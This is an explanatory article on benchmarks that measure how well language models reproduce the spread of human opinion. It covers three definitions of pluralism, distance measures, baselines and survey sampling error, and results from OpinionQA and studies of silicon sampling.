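# Benchmarks of how well language models represent the spread of human opinion

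## What it means for a model to represent a spread of opinion

Large language models are the programs that write the replies in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them contested questions about subjects such as politics, morals, child-rearing and diet. A model may give the same answer every time, set out the competing positions, or give answers that vary between conversations much as different people's answers would. Researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers) to find out which of these a given model does.

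The spread of opinion matters partly for practical reasons. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that people use language models to support decisions in policy design, public communication and health guidance. For someone drafting a vaccine leaflet, knowing how opinion divides is much more useful than knowing only the most typical opinion. The share of a group that gives each possible answer to a question is usually called an opinion distribution. A model also has an opinion distribution.

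### Where a model's probabilities come from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the text is a survey question with options A, B and C, followed by the word "Answer". The model might assign a probability of 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. Those probabilities are its opinion distribution for that question, and asking the question 1,000 times in fresh conversations will produce A about 600 times.

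The spread of a model's answers is harder to measure when the answers are full sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but many sentences can express the same answer, so researchers have to decide which sentences' probabilities to add together. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a model predicting a coin toss, where it is unclear which outcome a reply such as "probably heads" should count toward.

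A model's probabilities come from training, which has two main phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the continuation of books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the standard term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. A base model continues documents, and it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar, like an unedited web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replies to the same words with two sentences about Bush and the dates of his two terms.

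Post-training is everything developers do to turn the first kind of behaviour into the second. They usually train the model first on examples of instructions with good responses, then on preferences between responses. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model on the comparisons to predict which response people would prefer, and they then adjust the language model to produce more of the responses predicted to win. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes DPO as far simpler and cheaper. Many recipes now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer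 can check, such as mathematics and code.

For opinion questions the important thing is that the two phases aim at different targets. Wagner and Abend explain the difference with a biased coin. Say it lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that has learned to reproduce a faithful record of the tosses should put 0.6 on heads. A model that has learned to guess the next toss correctly should answer "heads" always, because that guess wins most often. Pretraining resembles the record-keeping and post-training resembles the guessing: it rewards single responses, and no single response can be 60 percent heads. (Developers do add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, so the collapse onto one answer need not be complete.)

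A base model's probabilities follow what people write, which is a skewed sample of what people think, so they are not equivalent to an opinion poll. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow. Models may likewise underrepresent opinions that people hold but rarely express.

### Three definitions

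Most researchers now use the vocabulary from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three possible meanings of "pluralism" in a model. To illustrate these, suppose a careful survey asks one town's adults whether a public library should fine people who return books late, and finds 50 percent against any fines, 30 percent in favour of fining adults but not children, and 20 percent in favour of fining everyone.

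**Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable positions on a question in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Designers may add further limits, such as for safety. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or which the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. On library fines, an Overton-pluralistic response describes all three positions. The definition sets no threshold for a significant swath, so if 2 percent of respondents had wanted to ban late returners for life, someone would have to decide whether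 that was enough.

**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to. The perspective may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. A model asked to answer as someone who thinks rules should apply equally to all ages should reject the exemption for children, even if it would answer differently unprompted. Groups are harder to represent than values. If the model is asked to answer as a retired resident of the town, but retired residents disagree with each other, no single reply is faithful to the group. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using one of the other definitions in that case.

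**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the reference population does, that is, the people whose answers the model's are compared with. Over a thousand conversations, the model should oppose fines in about 500, support fines for adults only in about 300, and support fines for everyone in about 200. Several measures of the distance between distributions are in use, and how close the model must come depends on which one is chosen.

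### How the three come apart

Sorensen and colleagues warned that one model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions at once, and the library example shows why. Suppose a model always replies that some residents want no fines, some would fine adults only and some would fine everyone. The model is perfectly Overton-pluralistic, but readers can't tell from its reply that the first group is two and a half times the size of the last. Because the reply never picks an option, there are also no choices to count and compare with the survey.

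If a model matches the survey exactly, half its users hear that fines are wrong, and a fifth hear that everybody should pay them. Each user gets one view, and none learns that the town disagrees. Wagner and Abend make this point with the shape of the Earth. They imagine a model whose answers follow an American survey, with 80 percent "round", 10 percent "flat" and 10 percent "not sure". In one conversation out of ten, it says with full confidence that the Earth is flat. They would prefer a single response saying that most people believe the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority believes otherwise. Their objection does not depend on the minority being wrong. Every camp has a case on library fines, and sampling one view per conversation still hides the disagreement from the person asking.

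This seems right for a chatbot with one reader per answer. It is much less persuasive for a social scientist who draws a thousand answers to try out a questionnaire, because the scientist sees them all and needs them to differ. A response that states the percentages ("about half the town opposes fines...") would serve many readers of both kinds, but the model has to get the percentages right, and Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated.

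Steerability can also occur alone. A model might always oppose fines when asked for its view, but still argue faithfully for any position on request. Users who don't know to request other positions would see only that one opinion.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports a case in which post-training reduced a model's distributional pluralism but increased its Overton pluralism. The study compared the base version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with its post-trained chat version on 434 short yes-or-no questions about controversial topics. Each version answered every question five times, and GPT-4 sorted the responses into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side. The chat model's responses mostly presented both sides, were about eleven times as long, and varied far less between samples. A researcher who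 measured only that variation would have seen the fall in distributional pluralism and missed the rise in Overton pluralism. The models are old and small, and "both" is a generous category because a response can mention two sides and still omit a third position. The case is still good evidence that a score on one definition cannot substitute for a score on another.

### Whose opinions count

All of this took the adults of one town as the standard. The library's members, its staff or the country as a whole might split differently, and if they do, a model that matches one group will not match the others. This problem is most obvious for distributional pluralism, but it also affects the other definitions. Whether a view has enough support to belong in an Overton-pluralistic response depends on whose support counts, and nobody can check an answer given "as a retired resident" without knowing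 what retired residents think. A claim that a model is pluralistic therefore can't be tested unless it names a reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose chatbot and leave the question open.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) classifies the studies it surveys by which of the three kinds of pluralism they evaluate and by the type of reference population they use. The population may be an aggregate (a defined population taken whole), a country or region singled out for comparison, or a subgroup defined by social or demographic traits. A national average and the average for people under 30 are different targets even when both come from the same questionnaire.

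They also give a hypothetical example of how much an aggregate score can hide. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In one group 80 percent choose option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model predicts the reverse, with 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second. The overall share choosing A is 50 percent for both the humans and the model, so the aggregate matches perfectly even though the prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. An aggregate score alone cannot rule out such a case.

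Dividing respondents into ever finer groups does not solve the problem, because each percentage is then based on fewer people. A survey of a thousand people may include only a handful who share a given age band, sex and religion, so a model that seems to misrepresent their opinion may only be failing to match sampling noise. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model should preserve agreement between groups. If young and old people answer alike, a model whose answers differ by age is reproducing a stereotype.

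Their search, which ran to October 14, 2026, found 70 relevant works. Of these, 29 stated both a kind of pluralism and a real human reference population clearly enough to classify. Some papers evaluated more than one combination, which gives 38 classified evaluations in all:

| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
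| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

Only four papers in the count were Overton papers. One likely reason is that national surveys already supply percentages for thousands of questions, whereas somebody has to collect and check the list of reasonable positions on each topic. No study in the count tested whether a response covers the positions that people in a particular country or subgroup regard as reasonable. These figures need some care because a single coder classified the papers, using strict rules that did not treat researchers' own labels as decisive. For example, one of the four Overton papers has "distributional pluralism" in its title, but Wu and Bodhwani classified it as Overton because it measured coverage.

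### Why anyone wants this, and when a match is a bad idea

Sorensen and colleagues give several reasons to want pluralism in a model. Preference training fits a model to something like the average preference and treats variation around it as noise, although that variation is often of interest. Chatbots tend to give confident but inconsistent advice, and their advice sways people, so presenting several reasonable views leaves users more room to deliberate. Steerability matters to anyone whose outlook differs from the model's default. Distributional pluralism matters mainly to people who use a model to simulate a population or pilot a survey. A final reason, long familiar in political philosophy, is that tolerating competing values is good in itself.

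Matching public opinion is not always the right goal. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model will often repeat a harmful opinion if many people hold it, and that a company may reasonably want a customer-service system to behave the same way every time. The objection is stronger on questions of fact. Wagner and Abend argue that even if 10 percent of a population believes the Earth is flat, a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give that belief a 10 percent probability. Listing every view on such questions can also create false balance, by presenting a fringe claim as equal to an established finding. And where people do agree, a model that gives the same answer every time represents them accurately, so a lack of variety is not in itself a fault.

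Knowing exactly what people think does not settle what to do about it. The library's board could know the exact 50/30/20 split and still have to decide whether to charge fines. Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction for models. A system that estimates public opinion should preserve the actual shares, while one that helps a town meeting deliberate might give the 20 percent as much space as the 50 percent.

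## How a model's answers are scored against a population's

Researchers measure how well a model matches public opinion by comparing its opinion distribution with one from a survey and reducing the difference to a number. Suppose a survey asks people how much they trust their local council, and 40 percent answer "a great deal", 30 percent "a fair amount", 20 percent "not much" and 10 percent "not at all". These shares form the list (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the model's probabilities for the same options form a second list. Researchers can obtain the model's probabilities in several ways, and the choice affects the result, but the scoring works the same way for all of them.

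### Measuring the gap on one question

The simplest measure is total variation distance. For each answer, take the difference between the two shares and drop the sign, then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. The sum is halved because probability wrongly added to one answer must be missing from another, so every error is counted twice. If the model always picks "a fair amount", its distribution is (0, 1, 0, 0), the differences are 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the distance is 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) scores models by this distance, averaged over questions and groups.

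Total variation takes no account of the order of the answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, imagine a question to which everybody answers "a great deal". A model that always picks "a fair amount" and one that always picks "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is obviously nearer. They therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. When the answers have an order, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compute it from running totals. Let F(i) be the share of people who chose option i or an earlier one, and G(i) the same total for the model:

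W(P, Q) = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|

On the council question, the running totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the people, and 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the model that always picks option 2. The gaps between them add up to 0.8.

OpinionQA, the benchmark of American polling questions that Santurkar and colleagues built, turns this distance into a score called alignment:

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

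N is the number of answer options, not counting refusals. The largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when all the people choose the option at one end of the scale and the model puts all its probability on the option at the other end. A perfect match scores 1. The model that always picks option 2 scores 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

The table adds three other ways of answering the council question, along with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

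| Model's behaviour | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always option 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always option 4 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Spreads evenly over all four | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Which of the first two rows scores better depends on the measure. For a model that always gives the same answer, total variation is lowest when that answer is the most popular one, and Wasserstein distance is lowest when it is the median respondent's answer.

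One weakness of Wasserstein distance is that it requires a number for each answer. Numbering the answers 1 to 4 treats the step from "not much" to "not at all" as equal to the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", but respondents may not see the steps as equal. Some options don't fit on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately and give a final option such as "neither" the average value of the others. The distance is meaningless for questions about religion or employment status, because their answers have no order.

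Jensen–Shannon divergence works without an order. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the people's answers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y)/Q(y))

This is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = ½(P + Q):

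JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms, as in the table. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers, but its values are harder to interpret. It is also easily confused with the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is its square root. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 minus the distance as its measure of similarity. The evenly spread model has a divergence of 0.04 and a distance of 0.20, so its similarity to the people would be 0.96 if calculated from the divergence and 0.80 if calculated from the distance. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which quantity they report and which base of logarithm they use.

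The choice of measure can change how models rank, though total variation and Jensen–Shannon mostly agree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets of human answers, reports a correlation of 0.92 between them. They can still rank closely matched models differently. GPT-4.1 was 0.002 ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on total variation and 0.001 behind it on Jensen–Shannon. Other pairs of measures disagree more. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares models with human answers to security surveys, reports that models looked close to the humans on Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that most looked much worse, and ranked differently, on a chi-square measure. In its usual form, chi-square divides each squared error by the expected share, so errors on rare answers count heavily.

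Entropy measures something else, the spread of a single distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers divide by that maximum. The council answers have an entropy of 1.85 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.92 after dividing. A model whose distribution is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) has the same entropy, although it represents a mostly trusting town as mostly distrustful. Comparing entropies can therefore reveal that a model's answers are too narrow, but not that they are right. Rank correlation compares only the order of the answers, so it can miss that a model's answers are too narrow. A model with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 has the four answers in the correct order, so its rank correlation with the people is perfect, even though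 it leaves out nearly all of their disagreement.

### Why a score needs a baseline

The last row of the table has the best result on every measure, but a model could get it without reading the question. Even an alignment of 0.83 on this question is therefore not evidence that a model knows anything about the population's opinions.

The same thing happens on real data. In the tests by Meister and colleagues, spreading probability evenly over the options gave an average total variation distance of 0.363. Putting all the probability on each group's most popular answer gave about 0.71, nearly twice as bad. GPT-4's answer probabilities also did worse than an even spread, scoring 0.550, although the percentages it stated when asked scored 0.229.

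A raw score of this kind mixes up two things, knowing what people think and declining to commit. One remedy is to build the baseline into the score. Hu and colleagues define theirs as

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

where U is the even spread. A perfect prediction gets 100 and the even spread gets 0. On the council question, always picking option 2 gets 100 × (1 − 0.7/0.2), which is −250. (In practice they divide by the average of TV(P, U) over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people themselves split evenly.) Of the 45 models they tested in 2025, the best scored 40.8 and ten scored below zero. They considered a majority-answer baseline, but it would have included some knowledge of the population, and they wanted zero to mean no skill.

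The baseline also differs between surveys. Suh and colleagues report that an even spread has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA questions and 0.208 on questions from the General Social Survey, another American survey. A model that scored 0.18 on both would be no better than an even spread on the first and somewhat better on the second. Suh and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, although several of the models they prompted did worse.

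Comparisons between groups have the same problem, and it is harder to spot there. Suppose one group's answers to a four-point question are distributed (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and another's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). A model that has no information about either group and spreads its answers evenly has an alignment of 0.93 with the first and 0.63 with the second, so it would seem to represent the first group far better.

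Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this accounts for much of what early studies found. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, to remove any preference for an option's position or letter. They used KL divergence because most of the questions had no natural order. Every model's answers were closer to an even spread than to those of the American population or of any state. GPT-4 was the model nearest to the humans, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. The models' "alignment" with a subgroup rose with the entropy of the subgroup's answers, and the pattern held on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models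 represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and these are the age group and the marital group whose answers are furthest from even.

Because these models answer almost at random, the score cannot show whether they represent older people well. The models are old, and the objection would apply less to a model whose answers are concentrated on fewer options. Still, an easy check is to score an even spread of answers against each group and compare the resulting ranking of groups with the model's.

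The gap between a model and the public can also be compared with gaps between groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues use the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, for example. Such comparisons give a reader some sense of how large a 0.1 difference in alignment is. The comparison with a blind guess is still needed, because a blind guess may also score about as close to the public as a moderately unusual group of people does.

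### Errors that cancel and answers that vanish

Errors in opposite directions can cancel when groups are averaged. In a case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps the two probabilities. The total variation distance between the model's answers and the people's is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group.

A third model could give A a probability of 0.5 for both groups. Its overall distance would also be 0, and its distance from each group would be 0.3. The overall score is therefore the same whether a model's answers match each group, are identical for both groups or are swapped between them. Averaging can cancel errors within groups but cannot add to them, so the overall distance is at most the weighted average of the group distances. A bad overall score therefore proves that there are errors within groups.

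To test whether naming a group helps, Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the model's distance from the group without the name in the prompt, then subtracting its distance with the name. If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 by default and 0.2 when told to answer as the first group, its distance from that group rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The difference is −0.3, which means the instruction had a strong effect but moved the model's answers away from the group's. A researcher who checked only whether the answers changed would have counted this as successful steering. An average over many groups can also hide one badly represented group among twenty well-represented ones, and reporting the worst group's score beside the average would reveal it.

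A model can also score well while giving no probability to an answer that some people chose. In another of their examples, members of a subgroup choose among three answers in shares of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model will never give the answer that one person in ten holds. A prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would have the same distance and include every answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence does separate the two predictions, at 0.057 and 0.010, but both values are small and neither shows that an answer is missing. KL divergence from the people to the model would be infinite for the first prediction. Hu and colleagues reasonably give this as a reason to avoid KL, since a single infinite value ruins an average, but the same property makes it sensitive to a missing minority answer. The practical solution is to report a distance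 and, separately, how often the model gives no probability to an answer that a real share of people chose.

That second figure depends on how many answers the researcher draws. If 2 percent of people hold a view, and a model gives each view exactly as often as people hold it, a sample of 30 answers will still miss that view more than half the time.

### Scoring a set of viewpoints

An Overton-pluralistic response has no shares to compare, so it needs other measures. Wu and Bodhwani use two fractions. Call the set of viewpoints that people hold H and the set in the model's response R:

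coverage = (number of viewpoints in both H and R) / (number in H)

validity = (number of viewpoints in both H and R) / (number in R)

In the library example, the town held three positions: no fines, fines for adults only and fines for everyone. Suppose a response mentions no fines, fines for everyone, fines that double each week and suspending the borrower's card, and nobody in the town holds the last two views. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/4. Both measures are necessary because a model can raise its coverage by listing many positions, and can get perfect validity by mentioning only one that someone in the town holds.

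Counting the viewpoints in a response requires judging whether two differently worded sentences express the same one. A response that states one position three ways should get credit for it once. Coverage also gives every viewpoint the same weight, so leaving out the half of the town that opposes fines lowers the score as much as leaving out the fifth that would fine everyone. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OvertonBench, a benchmark of written answers, replaces the yes-or-no matching with ratings from 1 to 5 of how well a response represents each person, then averages the ratings within clusters of people who share an opinion.

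Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measure coverage and a counterpart of validity in free text without sorting it into viewpoints. A program turns each human and model response into a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. Coverage is the share of human responses with a model response nearby, and the counterpart of validity is the share of model responses with a human response nearby. In their illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Three of the four human responses have a match, as do two of the model's three. The two lasso answers count separately, so common ideas weigh more than they would in a list of distinct viewpoints.

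Their tasks were creative ones rather than political questions, but they included a baseline that opinion studies could copy. They held back a second sample of people, the same size as the model's sample, and scored it as if it were a model. On tasks like the rope one, these people covered 0.889 of the first sample, so a realistic target for a model was about 0.89, not 1. The five small open models they tested averaged 0.352. The models scored higher on validity, at 0.944 compared with 0.900 for the people. People come up with odd ideas that nobody else in the sample had, so a model that beats them on validity may just be avoiding unusual answers.

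### Error in the survey itself

The survey's percentages are estimates from a sample, but every formula above treats them as the true shares. If the true shares on the council question are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the shares in a random sample of 1,000 people will differ from them by a total variation distance of about 0.02 on average. The average distance is about 0.04 with 300 people and about 0.20 with ten, which is as far from the true shares as the even spread is. A model that gave the true shares exactly would still get these distances as its average score.

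Sampling error in the survey sets a floor on the measured distance, even for a perfect model. Averaging over hundreds of questions does not remove this floor, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. The floor also narrows the gaps between good models' scores. With 300 respondents per question, a model whose true distance from the population is 0.02 would score only about 0.005 worse than a perfect one.

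Suh and colleagues estimate the floor by bootstrapping. They draw respondents at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. They then compute the new sample's answer shares and measure their Wasserstein distance from the original shares. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the average distance as the floor, which was 0.031 on OpinionQA. An even spread of answers scores 0.178, so the usable part of the scale is about 0.15 wide. Their best prompted model scored 0.138, roughly a quarter of the way from the even spread to the floor.

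The floor is much higher for small groups. It is 0.012 for white respondents and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up less than 1 percent of the sample in one of the surveys. After training on survey data, the small model Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.097 from white respondents and 0.159 from Muslims. The survey's own noise could account for most or all of the gap between these two scores (0.062), because the gap between the two floors is larger (0.077). The scores therefore don't establish that the model represents Muslims worse.

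Sampling noise also limits correlations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with survey averages from many societies. It splits each society's respondents into halves, checks how well the halves agree, and estimates that a model that reproduced the true averages exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with the measured ones. About a fifth of the measured variation between societies was sampling noise. This noise makes societies look more different than they are, so a model seems to understate their differences more than it does.

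If researchers estimate a model's distribution by drawing answers, that estimate also has sampling error. Meister and colleagues found that 30 draws from the true human distribution gave an average distance of 0.115 from that distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) corrects for this error by simulating a perfect sampler with the same number of draws and reducing the model's distance by the sampler's expected distance.

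Some benchmarks limit sampling error by excluding small groups. For its tests on demographic groups, SimBench uses only groups with at least 300 respondents, and it leaves out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 because the samples would have been too small. In the rest of SimBench, two of the 20 datasets allow groups as small as ten. A badly worded question or a poor translation shifts every respondent's answers in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't correct the error, and bootstrapping doesn't detect it because it measures only sampling error.

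Small differences near the top of a ranking deserve little weight. The two best entries in the ranking by Meister and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus and GPT-4, scored 0.226 and 0.229, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

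## Comparisons with American opinion polls

Opinion polls suit this kind of comparison because pollsters have already put multiple-choice questions to thousands of people and published the percentages who chose each answer, both for the whole country and for groups within it. A researcher only has to put the same questions to a model.

Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA in 2023, and it became a model for later benchmarks. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, on subjects ranging from guns and abortion to privacy and personal relationships. Thousands of people had answered each poll, and Pew had recorded details such as their age, religion, income and politics. Santurkar and colleagues used these records to calculate opinion distributions for the country and for each of 60 demographic groups.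 They applied Pew's weights, which correct for an unbalanced sample by counting some respondents more heavily than others.

The researchers tested nine models from two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the developers had trained the other five further on human feedback. The researchers gave each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability that the next token would be each letter. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.1 to B, 0.1 to the letter for refusing to answer, and 0.5 to words that are not options. The method ignores those words, sets the refusal aside and rescales the probabilities of A and B to 0.75 and 0.25. The refusal rate is 0.1 out of the 0.5 that went to any letter, or 20 percent. Real refusal rates were far lower, sometimes 1 or 2 percent for the feedback-trained models, although developers encourage such models not to take sides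 on contentious issues. Such a model may avoid taking a side on abortion in conversation but still pick a letter on a questionnaire.

### How far the models were from the public

Santurkar and colleagues mainly test representativeness, which is the average alignment score (based on Wasserstein distance) between a population's answers and a model's answers when the prompt contains only the question. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the country as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

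The scores for particular groups are more revealing. Here are some of them for two base models, ada and davinci, and two models trained on human feedback:

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
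| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base models are closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that the workers who supplied feedback for an earlier OpenAI model were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models, so they do not claim that these workers' opinions caused the shift.

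text-davinci-003 matches every group in the table less closely than davinci does, so this result does not show a move towards liberals. Its score for liberals is 0.721, against 0.774 for davinci. The drop is largest for the very conservative.

It is also odd that ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models, has the highest score in every row. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that early models answered almost at random and so most resembled whichever groups were most divided, which would explain ada's scores. OpinionQA's ranking is therefore weak evidence that the base models had learned more about the public than the later ones.

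text-davinci-003 scored low for a different reason. On most questions it put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the option it chose was at least some group's favourite by sharpening each group's opinion distribution until nearly all of it lay on the most popular answer. (Raising shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the tenth power and rescaling them, for instance, would leave more than 0.99 on the first answer.) On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. A study that recorded only each group's favourite answer would have found that the model represented Democrats very well, and would have missed that Democrats disagree among themselves.

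### Steering, consistency and a warning

A model that represents a group badly by default may still represent it well when asked. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues chose 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, and used three kinds of prompt to tell the models which group to represent. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, mentioned it in a short self-description, or told the model to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever version gave the closest match to the group's answers. This scoring is generous, because someone without the poll results would not know which version to pick.

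Every model except ada moved modestly closer to the groups' opinions, but most groups gained by a similar amount, so the groups that a model had represented worst usually stayed worst. These similar gains might mean that the models had learned something about each group's opinions, or only that a longer prompt made them better at answering questionnaires. Comparing the answers given "as a Republican" with Democrats' answers as well as Republicans' would help to separate the two explanations.

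The last test, consistency, measures whether a model resembles the same groups of people on every topic. If its answers are closest overall to those of liberals, its score for ideology is the share of topics on which liberals are still the closest group. The final score averages these shares over traits such as ideology, income and religion. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, for example, were closest to conservatives on religion. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because the measure counts only which group is closest, and the margins in the table are often around 0.01. Santurkar and colleagues also note that people hold seemingly inconsistent views, so a low score is not necessarily a fault.

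"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" describes OpinionQA as a probe and warns developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion by default, and matching some groups perfectly would include reproducing their racist views. Even steering a model successfully toward a group's opinions has a drawback if it gives people a chatbot that only ever agrees with them.

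### The early argument over silicon sampling

Around the same time, political scientists were trying out language models as substitutes for survey respondents, a method now called silicon sampling. Argyle and colleagues made the early case for it in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote short descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, between 2012 and 2020. They then had the language model GPT-3 predict how each person had voted. The predictions matched the real choices about 90 percent of the time, according to the summary in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a November 2026 report by the American survey company Verasight.

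The model's accuracy was impressive given that it wasn't built to predict votes, but votes are easy to predict. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a description that mentions a person's party largely reveals their vote. A model can also make mostly correct predictions and still get the distribution badly wrong. For example, always guessing heads for a coin biased towards heads is usually right, but it implies that the coin never lands tails.

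Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, replied with a harder test. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo descriptions of people who had taken the same survey in 2016 and 2020, and had it fill in "feeling thermometers", which ask how warmly a person feels towards various groups. The overall synthetic averages looked very similar to the human ones, but the individual answers varied far less than people's do, as Verasight also notes in its summary. Researchers use the variation in answers to judge how certain an average is, so answers that vary too little make a finding look more certain than it is.

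The synthetic data was less accurate in reproducing the relationships between answers and personal traits. Political scientists often use regression to estimate how, say, education relates to warmth towards a group when age and party are held constant. Bisbee and colleagues found that these regressions would often have led to different conclusions with synthetic data than with human data. The same prompt also produced different results over three months, so researchers could not rely on rerunning a study to reproduce its results.

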